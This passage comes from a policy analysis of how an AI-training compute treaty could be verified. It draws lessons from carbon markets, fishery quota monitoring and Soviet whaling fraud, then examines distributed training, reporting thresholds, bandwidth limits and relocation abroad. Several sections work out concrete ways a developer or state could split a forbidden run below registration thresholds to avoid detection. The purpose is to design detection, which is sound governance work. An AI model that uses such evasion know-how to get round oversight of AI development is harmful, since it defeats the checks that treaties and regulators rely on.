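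An electricity limit could also end up relying on a hypothetical baseline, depending on how negotiators divide the total. If each country's share depended on its electricity use in a future reference year, operators would have a reason to run their chips as hard as possible that year. Credits for energy-saving chips would require an estimate of how much electricity a company would otherwise have used. Negotiators could avoid both problems by setting fixed amounts for named sites, or by using a reference year that has already passed.

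### Where the comparison breaks down

A carbon market caps total emissions across all sites, so a power plant may emit as much as it likes if it buys enough allowances. This works because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. The AI treaty drafts, however, limit the computation that goes into each model. If data centers could trade electricity allowances freely, one developer could buy enough for a forbidden training run while the total stayed under the cap. A treaty would therefore have to ban such trading or restrict how many allowances one developer could use, and would lose much of the flexibility that makes carbon markets cheap.

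Small errors also matter more for a limit on AI training than for a carbon market. If 1% of the emissions in a market escape detection, the harm to the climate is roughly proportional. But 1% of a year's computation at a 1 GW data center could be enough for a training run far above the strictest proposed limits, so a compliance rate that would be excellent for carbon dioxide could still allow a run that a treaty was meant to prevent.

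Carbon markets also depend on governments that can fine companies within their own borders. Joint Implementation, in which most governments supervised their own projects, is a closer and less encouraging precedent for a treaty between rivals. Canada also withdrew from the Kyoto Protocol when it was far from meeting its target.

The accounting in carbon markets is too slow for AI training. A European plant that emitted too much in January 2024 had until the end of September 2025, about 20 months later, to surrender allowances. RGGI collects data every quarter but settles accounts in full only after three years. The largest AI sites could finish a forbidden training run within weeks. American smokestack monitors already produce hourly figures, so the instruments don't cause the delay. A training limit could use equally frequent electricity readings, but someone with the authority to act at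 once would have to examine them within days.

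## What fishery quotas show about monitoring operators who can hide

Fishing boats are harder to monitor than power plants because they work far from shore and a crew can throw a fish overboard in seconds. Even so, some fisheries produce catch figures that regulators can rely on. In others, companies hid violations for years. The Soviet Union deceived its treaty partners about whaling for decades.

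### How regulators set and check a quota

A catch quota is an output limit on the fish that a fleet may take from a stock, which is a population that regulators manage as a unit. Each year a government or an international commission sets a total allowable catch, usually in tonnes, and normally divides it among countries, groups of fishers or single boats. Under individual transferable quotas, each boat has a share that its owner may use, lease or sell. An owner whose boat catches more than its share must obtain quota from someone else.

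A crew can evade a quota by discarding fish before anyone counts them, landing them secretly, or recording a scarce species as an abundant one. Regulators combine several checks because each has gaps:

| Check | What it records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Logbook | The crew's own count of each haul | The crew can write down false numbers |
| Landing inspection | The number and weight of fish that reach port | Misses fish discarded at sea |
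| Human observer | The catch as it comes aboard | Expensive, and the crew may distract the observer |
| Satellite position reports | Where and when the boat fished | Do not show what it caught |
| Onboard cameras | Fish coming over the side | Some species look alike on video, and lenses get dirty |
| Catch documents | The path of the fish from boat to buyer | Fail if the buyer helps the seller |

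### Cameras and logbooks in British Columbia

Before 2006, boats that fished with hooks or traps off British Columbia held separate licenses for halibut, rockfish and other bottom-dwelling species. Halibut crews who caught rockfish usually threw them back, often dead, so inspectors at the dock never saw them. Many crews had only one or two people and could not afford a full-time observer.

In 2006 the Canadian government and the fishing industry introduced individual quotas for the whole fleet and a camera system on the boats. In *Monitoring bycatch*, Stanley, McElderry and colleagues (2009) describe the incentives as a "carrot" and a "big stick". Fishers would gain tradable quotas but risked losing the fishery if they could not account for their discards. Fishers led the design of the system and had reason to want strict checks, because a quota share is worth little if other boats can secretly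 exceed theirs.

Each crew reports to a monitoring company when it departs and again when it finishes fishing, according to Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *The commercial groundfish integration program*. Cameras record whenever the crew hauls in its gear, and sensors track the boat's position. The crew records in a logbook how many fish of each species it caught in each haul, including discards. Crews must keep all rockfish, since most would die if thrown back and some species are hard to tell apart on video. When the boat lands, an independent contractor counts and weighs the catch. Within two weeks, reviewers watch the video of a random 10% of the trip's hauls, or at least one haul on a short trip.

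The video shows whether the crew logged its catch honestly, and the dockside count shows whether it got rid of any fish after logging them. If the numbers agree within a set tolerance, the logbook becomes the official record. If they don't, the owner may have to pay for a review of the entire trip and for an observer on the next one.

Partial monitoring can fail because people behave differently when they know someone is watching. If observers sailed on only some trips, a captain could obey the rules on those trips and break them on the others. British Columbia deals with this by recording every haul on camera and only afterward choosing which to review, so the crew can't tell which hauls reviewers will watch.

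Stanley, Olsen and Fedoruk (2009), in *Independent Validation of the Accuracy of Yelloweye Rockfish Catch Estimates*, tested the system on one species in its third year. They realized that the video sample could also provide a separate estimate of the total catch:

estimated catch = average number of fish per reviewed haul × total number of hauls

They made this calculation for each part of the fleet and added up the results. The estimate does not depend on the crews' honesty, because the cameras record the fish before anyone can discard them or write down a false number. The coastwide estimate closely matched both the logbook and dockside totals.

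The researchers wanted this test because the tolerances leave some room for cheating. A crew could leave 5% of its rockfish out of the logbook, dump another 5% before landing, and pass both comparisons. If every crew did this, the true catch could be 10% or more above the reported one. The video estimate had a margin of error of about 30%, which is too wide to rule out such a bias. But logbook and video counts matched closely for the hauls that reviewers watched, and the dockside counts matched the logbooks. Fishers had predicted this result, saying that the audit was hard enough to pass when they tried to count accurately and that nobody would risk failing it for a few extra fish.

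Of the 1,274 trips that year, 6% received no video review. Equipment failed on some trips, and crews sometimes neglected to switch it on. Other recordings were too dark to use or were obscured by water or slime on the lens. A later thesis, *Validation of Hook-and-Line Catch Estimates*, examined four more species and found the data good in most cases, though it criticized the sampling as not fully random. Stanley and Gravelle, in *The BC Groundfish EM Experience in Relation to Data Quality*, concluded that each check has weaknesses when used alone, but that the program would fail if any one were removed.

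Reviewing only a sample of the video keeps the cost down. Stebbins (2011) puts the cost at about 200 Canadian dollars per boat for each day at sea, or 3% of the value of the catch, in *Catch Accounting using Integrated Monitoring and an Audit Approach*. Stebbins works for the company that does the monitoring, but the figures come from research by Stanley. Reviewing all the video would raise the cost to about 500 dollars a day. Human observers would raise it to about 800 and would not necessarily provide better data. In a 2002 trial on halibut boats, catch totals from cameras and from observers agreed within 2%.

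### Two kinds of Atlantic tuna

One government regulates British Columbia's fleet, but Atlantic tuna boats come from many countries, and their limits are set by the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas (ICCAT), which has about 60 members. The Pew Charitable Trusts (2012) reported an estimate that between 2005 and 2011 the bluefin tuna catch in the eastern Atlantic and the Mediterranean exceeded ICCAT's quotas by 62%, or about 112,000 tonnes.

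ICCAT responded with lower limits and stricter checks. It cut the annual limit from 19,950 tonnes to 13,500 and shortened the season for boats that encircle whole schools with nets, as RTTNews' *ICCAT Slashes Atlantic Blue-fin Tuna Fishing Quota* reported. According to the European Union, ICCAT lowered the limit again in 2010, reduced the fleet's capacity, and tightened control over transfers of live tuna into cages. Many bluefin go to farms that fatten them before sale, so nobody weighs them when the boats catch them. Later rules provided for stereoscopic cameras, which film the fish from two angles so that inspectors can estimate the quantity transferred.

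Catch documents gave ICCAT a second source of information. In reviewing the catches for 2008 and 2009, its scientists compared each country's report with the documents that accompanied the fish and with declarations from the farms. ICCAT states that they replaced reported catches that were lower than the documents showed and filled in catches that countries had not reported.

The stock has since recovered. In 2018 ICCAT replaced its emergency recovery plan with an ordinary management plan but kept the existing monitoring, according to the European Union (2023). In November 2025 it raised the limit by nearly 20% to 48,403 tonnes because the stock was in good health, the fishing industry association Europêche reported. That is more than three and a half times the earlier limit of 13,500 tonnes.

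The lower limits, the smaller fleet and the new checks all arrived within a few years, so it is hard to tell how much of the recovery came from better monitoring. Estimates of when the cheating subsided also conflict. In the estimate Pew reported, the excess grew to 77% for 2008 to 2011, but ICCAT's scientific committee believed catches fell substantially from 2008.

ICCAT has done much worse with yellowfin tuna. Bylett (2026) reports in *Still no agreement for yellowfin tun allocation* that boats have exceeded the total limit for 12 years and that members failed again in November 2026 to agree on how to divide it. Without national shares, ICCAT can show that the fleets caught too much in total, but not that any one country broke a limit. A worldwide limit on AI electricity use would have the same problem. Governments would have to divide it among countries or sites before a meter reading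 could prove a violation.

### Whaling in the Soviet Union

The International Whaling Commission (IWC) has regulated whaling under a treaty that 15 nations signed in 1946. Ivashchenko and Clapham's *Too Much Is Never Enough* uses formerly secret industry reports and interviews with whalers to reconstruct how the Soviet Union evaded the treaty. Soviet fleets killed about 534,000 whales and left about 179,000 of them out of their reports to the IWC. In the Antarctic they killed 48,721 humpbacks and reported 2,710.

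Soviet state inspectors sailed with the whaling fleets, and in 1966 one group reported that 73% of its fleet's catch was illegal under the whaling rules. But the government set production targets that the fleets could not meet legally, and crews who met them earned bonuses of 25% to 60% of their salary. In 1968, when inspectors tried to stop one fleet from killing undersized whales, a vice-minister told them to work with the captains and do whatever was needed to reach the target. The inspectors often reported candidly, but their reports went to officials who wanted the whales killed, not to the International Whaling Commission.

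The false reports also distorted the IWC's rules. Soviet fleets in the North Pacific killed large numbers of small female sperm whales and reported them as males. The IWC concluded that whalers were killing too many males, so it lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 meters to shift hunting toward females, which were the ones in danger. Regulators enforcing an AI treaty could make a similar mistake if they relied on operators' own figures for the energy chips use per operation.

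Other countries had many reasons to suspect the Soviet Union. In the early 1960s it had four fleets in the Antarctic, although two could easily have caught its share of the catch limit. Humpbacks disappeared so quickly from the waters off eastern Australia and New Zealand that shore whaling stations had to close. Soviet crews returned two tags that they said came from a sperm whale and a fin whale, but scientists had fired both tags into humpbacks. Three experts assessing the stocks for the IWC found the Soviet data so odd that they left most of it out.

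No government made a formal accusation at the IWC. The treaty had no procedure for reporting another member's violations, and Norwegian officials feared that the Soviet Union would withdraw if they accused it. The deception did not become public until 1994.

Norway first proposed international observers in 1954, but the Soviet Union, often with Japan's help, delayed them until 1972. Soviet officials refused to discuss the plan until all whaling nations had joined the treaty, then until governments had ratified their shares of the catch, and then until they had renegotiated those shares. Meanwhile, in a secret report, scientists with one Soviet fleet cited an official figure that 60% of the Soviet Antarctic catch broke the rules, and predicted that humpbacks would disappear from the catch completely once observers arrived.

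Large-scale illegal whaling stopped when observers arrived. The International Whaling Commission counted most large whales in "blue whale units", each equal to one blue whale, two fin whales or six sei whales. In the last season before the observer scheme began, Soviet fleets in the Antarctic took about 2,134 units under a quota of less than 1,000. With catches still that high, a shortage of whales probably does not explain why the illegal whaling stopped so suddenly.

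Some cheating continued, however. Japanese and Soviet observers sailed on each other's ships, although Japan was buying Soviet whale meat and some of its own whalers were falsifying their catches. Ivashchenko and Clapham report that Japanese observers knew about at least some of the illegal catches and went along with them. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* describes how crews fooled other observers. Hunters who had killed a protected whale radioed the factory ship, and its crew distracted the observer for the half hour needed to cut up the animal. The Soviets killed at least 17 blue whales illegally in the scheme's first year.

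An inspector from another country may therefore not be independent. If two governments both want to exceed an AI training limit, each may overlook the other's violations in exchange for the same treatment. Rivals who fear each other's models have a stronger reason than Japan had to report what they find.

### Carlos Rafael's boats and fish company

In the New England fishery, boats report what they catch and dealers report what they buy. Regulators can compare the two, much as they can compare a power plant's emissions with its fuel records. The comparison is useful only if the boat and the dealer are separate businesses.

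Carlos Rafael, a fishing magnate in New Bedford, Massachusetts, owned about 40 boats and a licensed dealer, Carlos Seafood. He falsified both the fishing reports and the dealer reports, according to a case summary by the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime. The US Department of Justice says the false reports covered about 783,000 pounds of fish (355 tonnes) between 2012 and January 2016. Rafael had far more haddock quota than his boats could use, so he reported scarcer and more valuable species, such as cod, as haddock.

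Rafael normally sold fish at public auctions, where buyers inspect it before bidding. To hide mislabeled fish, he sold it to Carlos Seafood instead, so no outsider had to see it until the reports were complete. A New York dealer bought much of it for cash.

Federal officers dealt with Rafael's business almost daily, but the US fisheries agency, NOAA Fisheries, admits that it had little idea of the scale of the fraud. The fraud came to light in 2015, when Rafael put the business up for sale. Undercover tax agents posed as Russian criminals who wanted to buy it, and Rafael explained the scheme to them in 15 hours of recorded conversation. When officers searched the business, they found sales records that listed cod and flounder but hardly any haddock. A court sentenced Rafael to 46 months in prison. Rafael also had to pay more than $3.3 million in civil penalties and leave commercial fishing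 permanently.

The fraud also hurt honest fishers. Because Rafael did not need to buy quota for the scarce fish, the price of that quota fell, and other owners received less when they sold theirs.

DePiper and Holzer later proposed a way to detect such fraud without an informant. *Food and fraud* (2024) starts from the fact that fish of the same species, size and quality should sell for about the same price wherever a boat lands them. If a firm's "haddock" repeatedly sells at prices that these factors can't explain, some of it may be another species. Comparing prices is cheaper and faster than genetic testing, but it only identifies suspects. Researchers similarly used market statistics to estimate unreported catches of southern bluefin tuna. According to Ivashchenko and Clapham, it emerged in 2006 that Japan had illegally caught or imported this species for at least 20 years.

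### Random audits at a data center

Large data centers avoid some of the problems of fisheries because they do not move, there are few of the largest ones, and a verifier could keep instruments in each one all year. A treaty could copy much of the British Columbia system. The operator's list of declared work would replace the logbook, and the energy total could show whether the list left much out, although a meter bounds computation far less tightly than a dockside count bounds a catch.

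Video from a fishing boat shows the catch itself, and it is harder to replace in AI training because a power meter does not record what a chip computed. The verifier would need a tamper-proof record of the work, such as copies of the model's weights saved at regular intervals. It could then choose a segment of the training at random afterward and rerun it, as Baker and colleagues propose.

Random audits work best against violations that last a long time. Suppose a verifier examined a random 10% of days, and each examination would expose any covert training on that day. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take about 26 days at Colossus 2, so its chance of escaping detection would be 0.9²⁶, or about 6%. On average, the first day examined would be around the tenth. If the review then took two weeks, as it can in British Columbia, the verifier would learn of the run just before it ended. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP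 would take 38 minutes and have a 90% chance of escaping detection.

The fishery can tolerate these odds because a crew that misreports one haul does little damage. It can also tolerate a 5% margin of error in a logbook, but the same margin in a large data center's electricity metering would be enough to hide a forbidden training run.

### What could serve as the port

The dockside count in British Columbia works because nearly all valuable fish have to pass through a port, where someone other than the crew can weigh them. Trained models have no such choke point, because a model is a file that the developer can copy, send over a network or keep inside the building. The file's size also does not show how long the developer trained the model. A verifier would have to look for a choke point among the things a data center buys or sells.

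The closest equivalent to the catch documents that follow tuna would be a document that follows each chip from the factory to its site. Very few factories make these chips, and their counts don't depend on the data center's operator. The verifier would then know how much computing capacity the site had received, though not what the operator did with it. Chips sold before the treaty would have no documents, so inspectors would need to count them on site. A country that makes its own chips could also falsify the records at both the factory and the data center, so foreign inspectors would need access to its factories.

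Grid connections offer a different kind of check because a utility, like an independent fish dealer, keeps its own record of sales and wants to bill for every megawatt-hour. If a data center's meter shows less electricity than the utility sold to it, the verifier has a reason to investigate. This check disappears when the operator generates its own power or when one government controls both the operator and the utility, because the same party then fills in both reports, as Rafael did.

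At a shared site such as Colossus 2, invoices for cloud computing could help a verifier work out how much of the electricity each company used. Both the buyer and the seller have a copy, and a customer that has paid for a million chip-hours is unlikely to agree that it received half as many. But a developer that trains models in its own data centers does not need to buy computing. Google even designs its own AI chips, so it can do much of the work inside one company.

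A verifier could also adapt DePiper and Holzer's method to look for models that perform much better than expected from their declared training computation. This would be weaker evidence than a suspicious fish price, because a better algorithm could also explain the performance. A developer could avoid the comparison by using a model only within the company, much as Rafael kept mislabeled fish away from the auctions.

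## Splitting a run across sites and companies

A limit on each site or company gives developers a reason to split a training run into parts that each fall below it. Under a 10 MW reporting threshold, twenty 5 MW data centers would not have to report, although together they could match the training computation of Grok 3.

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś et al., 2025) distinguishes a large company that trains across its own distant data centers from a community that pools its computers over the internet. The company is the greater concern for a treaty because it already has the chips.

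### How several sites train one model

In the simplest method, each site has a full copy of the model and its own share of the data. At each step, the sites average their changes to the weights so that the copies stay identical. Chips within one data center work together in much the same way.

If the sites in a split run exchange data at every training step, the model learns as well as it would at a single site, but each exchange involves about as much data as the model contains. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* notes that Google split Gemini 2.5's training across nearby buildings in this way. Nvidia tested a similar method on a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 km apart.

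Epoch AI also designed a 10 GW training run that would use spare capacity at 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States. A data center beside each plant would draw 300 to 800 MW, and 4,800 km of fiber would connect the sites. Together they would hold about 3.7 million chips and could perform 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4.

Each step in this design takes about 5 seconds of computing, and Epoch AI allows another quarter of a second to exchange data between sites, so training would take at most 5% longer. Distance is a minor problem, since a signal crosses 4,800 km of fiber in 24 milliseconds. The larger problem is the model's size of 72 trillion parameters (weights), which would require a link of 6 million gigabits per second (Gbps) between neighboring sites, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. The network would still cost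 only about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

Splitting a run across sites requires long links between them, which can fail, and permits in many places. Epoch AI therefore expects companies to prefer single sites while they can get enough power, and to split runs at around 10 GW. Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that a lack of power and cooling is already pushing the largest clusters beyond single data centers. A verifier can't treat a split run as a sign of cheating, because honest developers have good reasons to split theirs.

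### Exchanging data less often

DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), which Google researchers introduced in 2023, works over much slower links. Each site trains alone for many steps before the sites combine their progress:

combined change = average over sites of (weights at the last exchange − weights now)

The sites use this average to calculate new shared weights and then continue training separately. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), sites can take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss of performance, which cuts the data they send by a factor of 500.

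A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces while the chips keep computing. Decoupled DiLoCo, from April 2026, also lets sites proceed without waiting for one another. A coordinating program merges updates from whichever sites are ready, so the run continues if one site fails or has slower chips. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbps. In a simulation with eight data centers, the method needed 0.84 Gbps, compared with 198 Gbps for ordinary training.

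Infrequent exchanges can make learning less efficient, because the copies drift apart and averaging them loses some of their progress. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as cutting the training computation by a factor of 1.5. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model that eight participants trained over slow connections of 100 megabits per second. With an exchange every 100 steps, the chips were busy 36% of the time. Exchanging every 1,000 steps raised that to 85%, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 18.7 to 28.2.

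Google's results are better. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) reports that models with up to 9 billion parameters performed about as well as conventionally trained ones when training was split across eight groups of chips. The groups exchanged part of the model at every step, over faster links.

### The largest runs over the internet

Communities that pool computers have trained much smaller models than the leading companies. About 20 participants, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, trained Covenant-72B, which Clark (2026) describes in *ImportAI 449* as comparable to an ordinary model from 2023 or 2024. The run took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4 and half the threshold of the strictest proposed ban. Macrocosmos has since announced distributed pre-training at the 100-billion-parameter scale in *Orion-100B*.

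Epoch AI found that the largest runs of this kind had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, these runs would catch up with frontier models in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, mainly because such communities would struggle to gather enough chips. A government or large company that wanted to evade a treaty would not have this problem.

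### A 100 MW run in twenty parts

Suppose a developer divides a 100 MW run among 20 sites of 5 MW, each with about 5,000 H100s, and a treaty requires reports only from sites above 10 MW, so none of them has to report. In 100 days the sites use 240 GWh, enough for about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 2.5 picojoules per FLOP. Scher and Thiergart consider almost the same division and argue that a government determined to break a treaty could easily afford it, even if splitting the run raised its cost by 30%.

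With fast fiber, the developer would lose little by dividing the run. Extrapolating to 20 sites from the trend that Epoch AI cites suggests that, with DiLoCo, the divided run would be equivalent to a single-site run of about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is still far above most of the proposed limits.

The sites could be connected by fairly ordinary network links. An update for a model with 400 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, contains 6.4 trillion bits. Sending one after every 5-second training step would require about 1,280 Gbps. Sending one every 100 steps would require about 13 Gbps, and compressing each number to 4 bits would reduce this to about 3 Gbps, which is within the range that Google used.

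Each site's meter would record 3,600 MWh in a 30-day month. A fast meter should still detect the regular power swings of training, because the chips within each site still work in step, but it would not show that the site was part of a larger run. Comparing the sites' meters might reveal the connection if the sites paused together. Participants in INTELLECT-1, an earlier run over the internet, trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then spent 7 minutes exchanging updates. Power at sites that worked this way would probably dip at the same time, but Streaming DiLoCo and Decoupled DiLoCo largely avoid such pauses.

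A verifier could use a combined register to find the full 100 MW if it knew which sites to add together. Whether it knows depends on who runs the sites and whether the register records each company's beneficial owner, the person or company that ultimately controls it, as well as its name. The table shows the largest total that each method of adding up the sites would give.

| Who runs the 20 sites | By site | By company | By beneficial owner | By model |
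|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 5 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Twenty subsidiaries of one company | 5 MW | 5 MW | 100 MW | 100 MW |
| Twenty independent companies renting chips to one developer | 5 MW | 5 MW | 5 MW | 100 MW |

With a 10 MW reporting threshold, however, the register would be empty. The reporting threshold has to be far below the size of run the treaty forbids. With a 1 MW threshold, the developer would need at least 100 sites to stay out of the register, and with a 16 kW threshold, at least 6,250.

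### Clusters too small to monitor

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) simulates a developer who stays below even the 16 kW line. A draft treaty by Scher, Rahman's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would leave clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents unregistered. The simulated developer connects such clusters over 100 Mbps internet links and can train for about two years. Rahman chose this long period assuming that a treaty would slow progress elsewhere, so the run would become obsolete more slowly.

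The simulation first discounts the computation performed to account for infrequent exchanges, compressed data and differences between the copies. It then corrects for model size, because a small cluster has little memory and the developer may have to train a small model for far longer than is efficient.

| Target, after losses from splitting | Clusters needed | Hardware cost | Equivalent efficient run at one site |
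|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Llama 3.1-405B) | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Breaking the strictest proposed ban would therefore be cheap. Rahman also concludes that hidden clusters could produce models as capable as current frontier models, but the simulation supports this less strongly. The most expensive network in the table has about 75,000 H100s, yet its result is equivalent to an efficient run about the size of GPT-4's 2023 run. Rahman considers the correction for model size too harsh in milder cases, since developers often deliberately train small models for longer to make them cheaper to use. The estimates for large networks are also uncertain, because they extrapolate from experiments with at most 16 copies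 of a model.

Rahman recommends a second threshold, based on memory. Fifty A100s compute about as fast as 16 H100s but have 4,000 gigabytes of memory instead of 1,280, so they can train a much larger model. If clusters with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory also had to register, the largest model that fits in an unregistered cluster would shrink from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. Research workstations and standard AI servers would remain exempt. The rule would raise the cost of a hidden 10²⁵ FLOP run by roughly half, to just under $50 million, but that would hardly deter a government.

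### Limits on the links between clusters

At registered sites, a treaty could also limit how fast groups of chips exchange data. Copies of a model in training must share their updates, while copies that answer users' questions can work separately. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, tested this idea on two servers with two A100s each, in a project that Scher supervised. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the servers, while text generation sent about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation came closest to their proposed limit of 1 megabyte per second, peaking at about 700 kilobytes per second.

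They then trained a model with DiLoCo, exchanging updates every 500 steps. This cut the total data sent from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but each exchange still produced a spike of 150 to 200 megabytes per second, which set off the alarm.

A strict limit on link speed would make small clusters much less useful to an evader. The proposed limit is 8 Mbps. In Rahman's simulation, reducing the link speed from 100 to 10 Mbps raised the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run from $31 million to $2.8 billion.

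A bandwidth limit at the edge of a 5 MW site would be less effective, because the site can hold a large model and train it internally. At 1 megabyte per second, an update for the 400-billion-parameter model would take nine days to send uncompressed, but only an hour or two with the 146-fold compression that Covenant-72B's developers achieved with negligible loss of quality. Exchanging updates only every hour or two would probably harm learning but might not prevent it. The verifier would therefore also need limits inside the site, around groups of perhaps 128 chips, the size that Scher and Thiergart use as an example.

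Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that engineers could install simple software limits within a few weeks. But the operator could easily falsify the software's readings, so a treaty between rivals would need trusted equipment and a way to find hidden cables. Loading a model onto the chips also exceeds the limit and would require an exception. It is unclear how well the limit would restrict reinforcement learning, in which many chips mostly generate text. For INTELLECT-2, more than 800 participants did this over the internet, often using slightly outdated copies of the model.

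These limits can't cover undeclared sites. Rahman considers it impractical to restrict those sites' internet connections or to look for training in internet traffic. A hidden cluster can operate on less than 40 Mbps of encrypted data, which is slower than an average American household connection.

### How other laws treat divided activities

The EU Emissions Trading System covers sites that burn fuel if their total capacity exceeds 20 MW of thermal input, the rate at which the fuel supplies heat. The system adds up all the units at a site, so a factory can't avoid coverage by replacing a 24 MW boiler with four 6 MW boilers. However, it treats sites separately even when they have the same owner. Copying this rule for AI training would leave the main loophole open, because small data centers can jointly produce a model that none of them could train alone.

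The US executive order of 2023 required reports on clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second and whose links were faster than 100 Gbps. The link-speed threshold would exclude sites connected at the 2 to 5 Gbps that Google used for its 12-billion-parameter model.

Financial law deals more directly with people who divide an activity to stay under a threshold. American banks must report large cash transactions, and it is illegal to split a deposit to avoid the report, even if the money is legal. Rahman proposes similar audits of organizations that appear to be hiding purchases of AI hardware. A treaty could likewise forbid dividing a run to avoid reporting. The verifier would then need evidence of intent, which is hard to find when companies also divide runs to get enough power.

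### What a combined register would cost

A lower reporting threshold means more sites to check. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate from 2023 that about 500 data centers worldwide exceeded 10 MW. A 5 MW threshold would cover many more, including sites that run classified government networks and have no AI chips. Registering AI chips instead of buildings would exempt most of these sites from registration, but inspectors would still have to confirm that the exempt sites had none.

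To add up sites by beneficial owner, the register would need ownership records from every country involved, and companies would lose some privacy. A state could still hide its control of a company.

Adding up electricity use by model would close the largest gap in the table, but it is the most intrusive option. Every cloud provider would have to record which customer used its chips and for which model, and the verifier would have to check those records against saved copies of the weights or samples of the work. Developers would reveal when they were training a large model and how much they were spending on it.

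Evidence from insiders would cost much less. Someone has to buy, install and repair the hardware at every site, so dividing a run increases the number of people who could report it. Rahman suggests copying the American program for securities fraud, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalty, and rates such programs as highly effective against companies but weak against governments, whose employees are harder for a foreign program to reach.

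## Moving training to countries outside the agreement

Even a complete register of sites and owners covers only the countries that have signed the treaty. A developer that has used up its electricity allowance at home could continue training in a country with no limit. Economists call this leakage.

For AI training, leakage could take three forms. A developer could build a data center abroad, which takes years and produces a large building that satellites can detect. It could rent chips in an existing foreign data center, which might require only a contract and a network connection. Or it could relocate abroad, along with its researchers and model weights, so that its former home state loses authority over it. Meters in member states would not record the electricity used abroad. If the developer moved existing work out of the country, the meters at home would show falling consumption, which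 a verifier could mistake for compliance.

A treaty could bind companies as well as sites and count a model's training wherever it took place, but the verifier would still need meter readings from a country that had not agreed to provide them.

### Large sites outside the United States and China

Most of the world's AI computing is in two countries. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) reports that in 2025 the United States hosted about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters, China 14% and the European Union less than 5%. In late November 2026, the five largest sites that Epoch AI tracked were all American. The largest, Colossus 2, had 1,246 MW for computing equipment, up from 946 MW earlier that month.

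Some sites elsewhere are already large enough for frontier training, as the estimates in Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya*, *OpenAI Stargate UAE* and *Microsoft Narvik Norway* show:

| Site | Power for computing equipment | Likely user |
|---|---|---|
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | 473 MW in October 2026 | Unknown |
| Stargate UAE, Abu Dhabi | 200 MW expected in December 2026, 1,000 MW in early 2028 | OpenAI |
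| Narvik, Norway | 92 MW expected in late 2026 | Microsoft |

The Nusajaya site grew from 50 MW at the end of 2024 to 473 MW in 21 months, although Epoch AI inferred the last increase from construction visible in the spring. It holds the equivalent of about 584,000 H100s. A customer who rented all of them could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about 50 days at 40% utilization. Epoch AI does not know who owns the chips, so a verifier would have trouble deciding which government to ask.

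Developers plan many more sites. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts announced projects totaling 5 GW each in the United Arab Emirates and India, 4 GW in South Korea, 3.6 GW in Canada, 3.5 GW in Saudi Arabia and 2.5 GW in Brazil. Some of these projects may never be finished, but public lists also miss many existing sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%.

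### How quickly a developer could move

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate how long a large AI data center takes to go from project approval to first operation. It typically takes 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These times leave out early planning, and a 100 MW site needs roughly another year to reach full capacity. The UAE is fast partly because officials can direct state-owned utilities to give AI projects priority. The estimates do not include delays from the war between the United States and Iran, which has made building in the Gulf riskier.

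Negotiators would therefore have about two years' warning if a developer built a new site, enough time to press the host country to join, but almost no warning if it rented existing chips.

In the same researchers' model, opening a 100 MW American data center a year late reduces its lifetime value to the owner by $543 million, while a doubling of electricity prices reduces it by $441 million. Chips and other computing equipment make up most of the construction cost, and their prices are about the same everywhere. A tax on electricity would therefore give companies only a modest reason to leave, but a strict cap would give them a much stronger one because it works like a delay with no end date.

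Singapore has already pushed data centers abroad by restricting them. It stopped approving new ones in 2019, partly because they used 7% of the country's electricity, and investors turned to neighboring Malaysia (Fortune, 2025). Cheap land and plentiful energy also drew them there. Nikkei Asia's *Malaysia's data center boom* mentions lower construction costs too. Still, the episode shows that when one country limits data centers, the industry can move to a convenient neighbor without such limits.

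### Why carbon markets caused little leakage

Researchers found that charging for carbon emissions in the EU moved less production abroad than economic models had often forecast. In *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?*, Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024) compared French manufacturers covered by the EU system with similar ones outside it from 2005 to 2012. The regulated companies cut emissions by 14–16%, with no detectable loss of output or jobs.

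The researchers checked whether the emissions had merely moved by looking at what the companies bought. If a manufacturer had outsourced its dirtiest work, its imports or the carbon content of its supplies should have risen. Neither did, and the companies did not switch to buying more electricity. They had invested in cleaner equipment.

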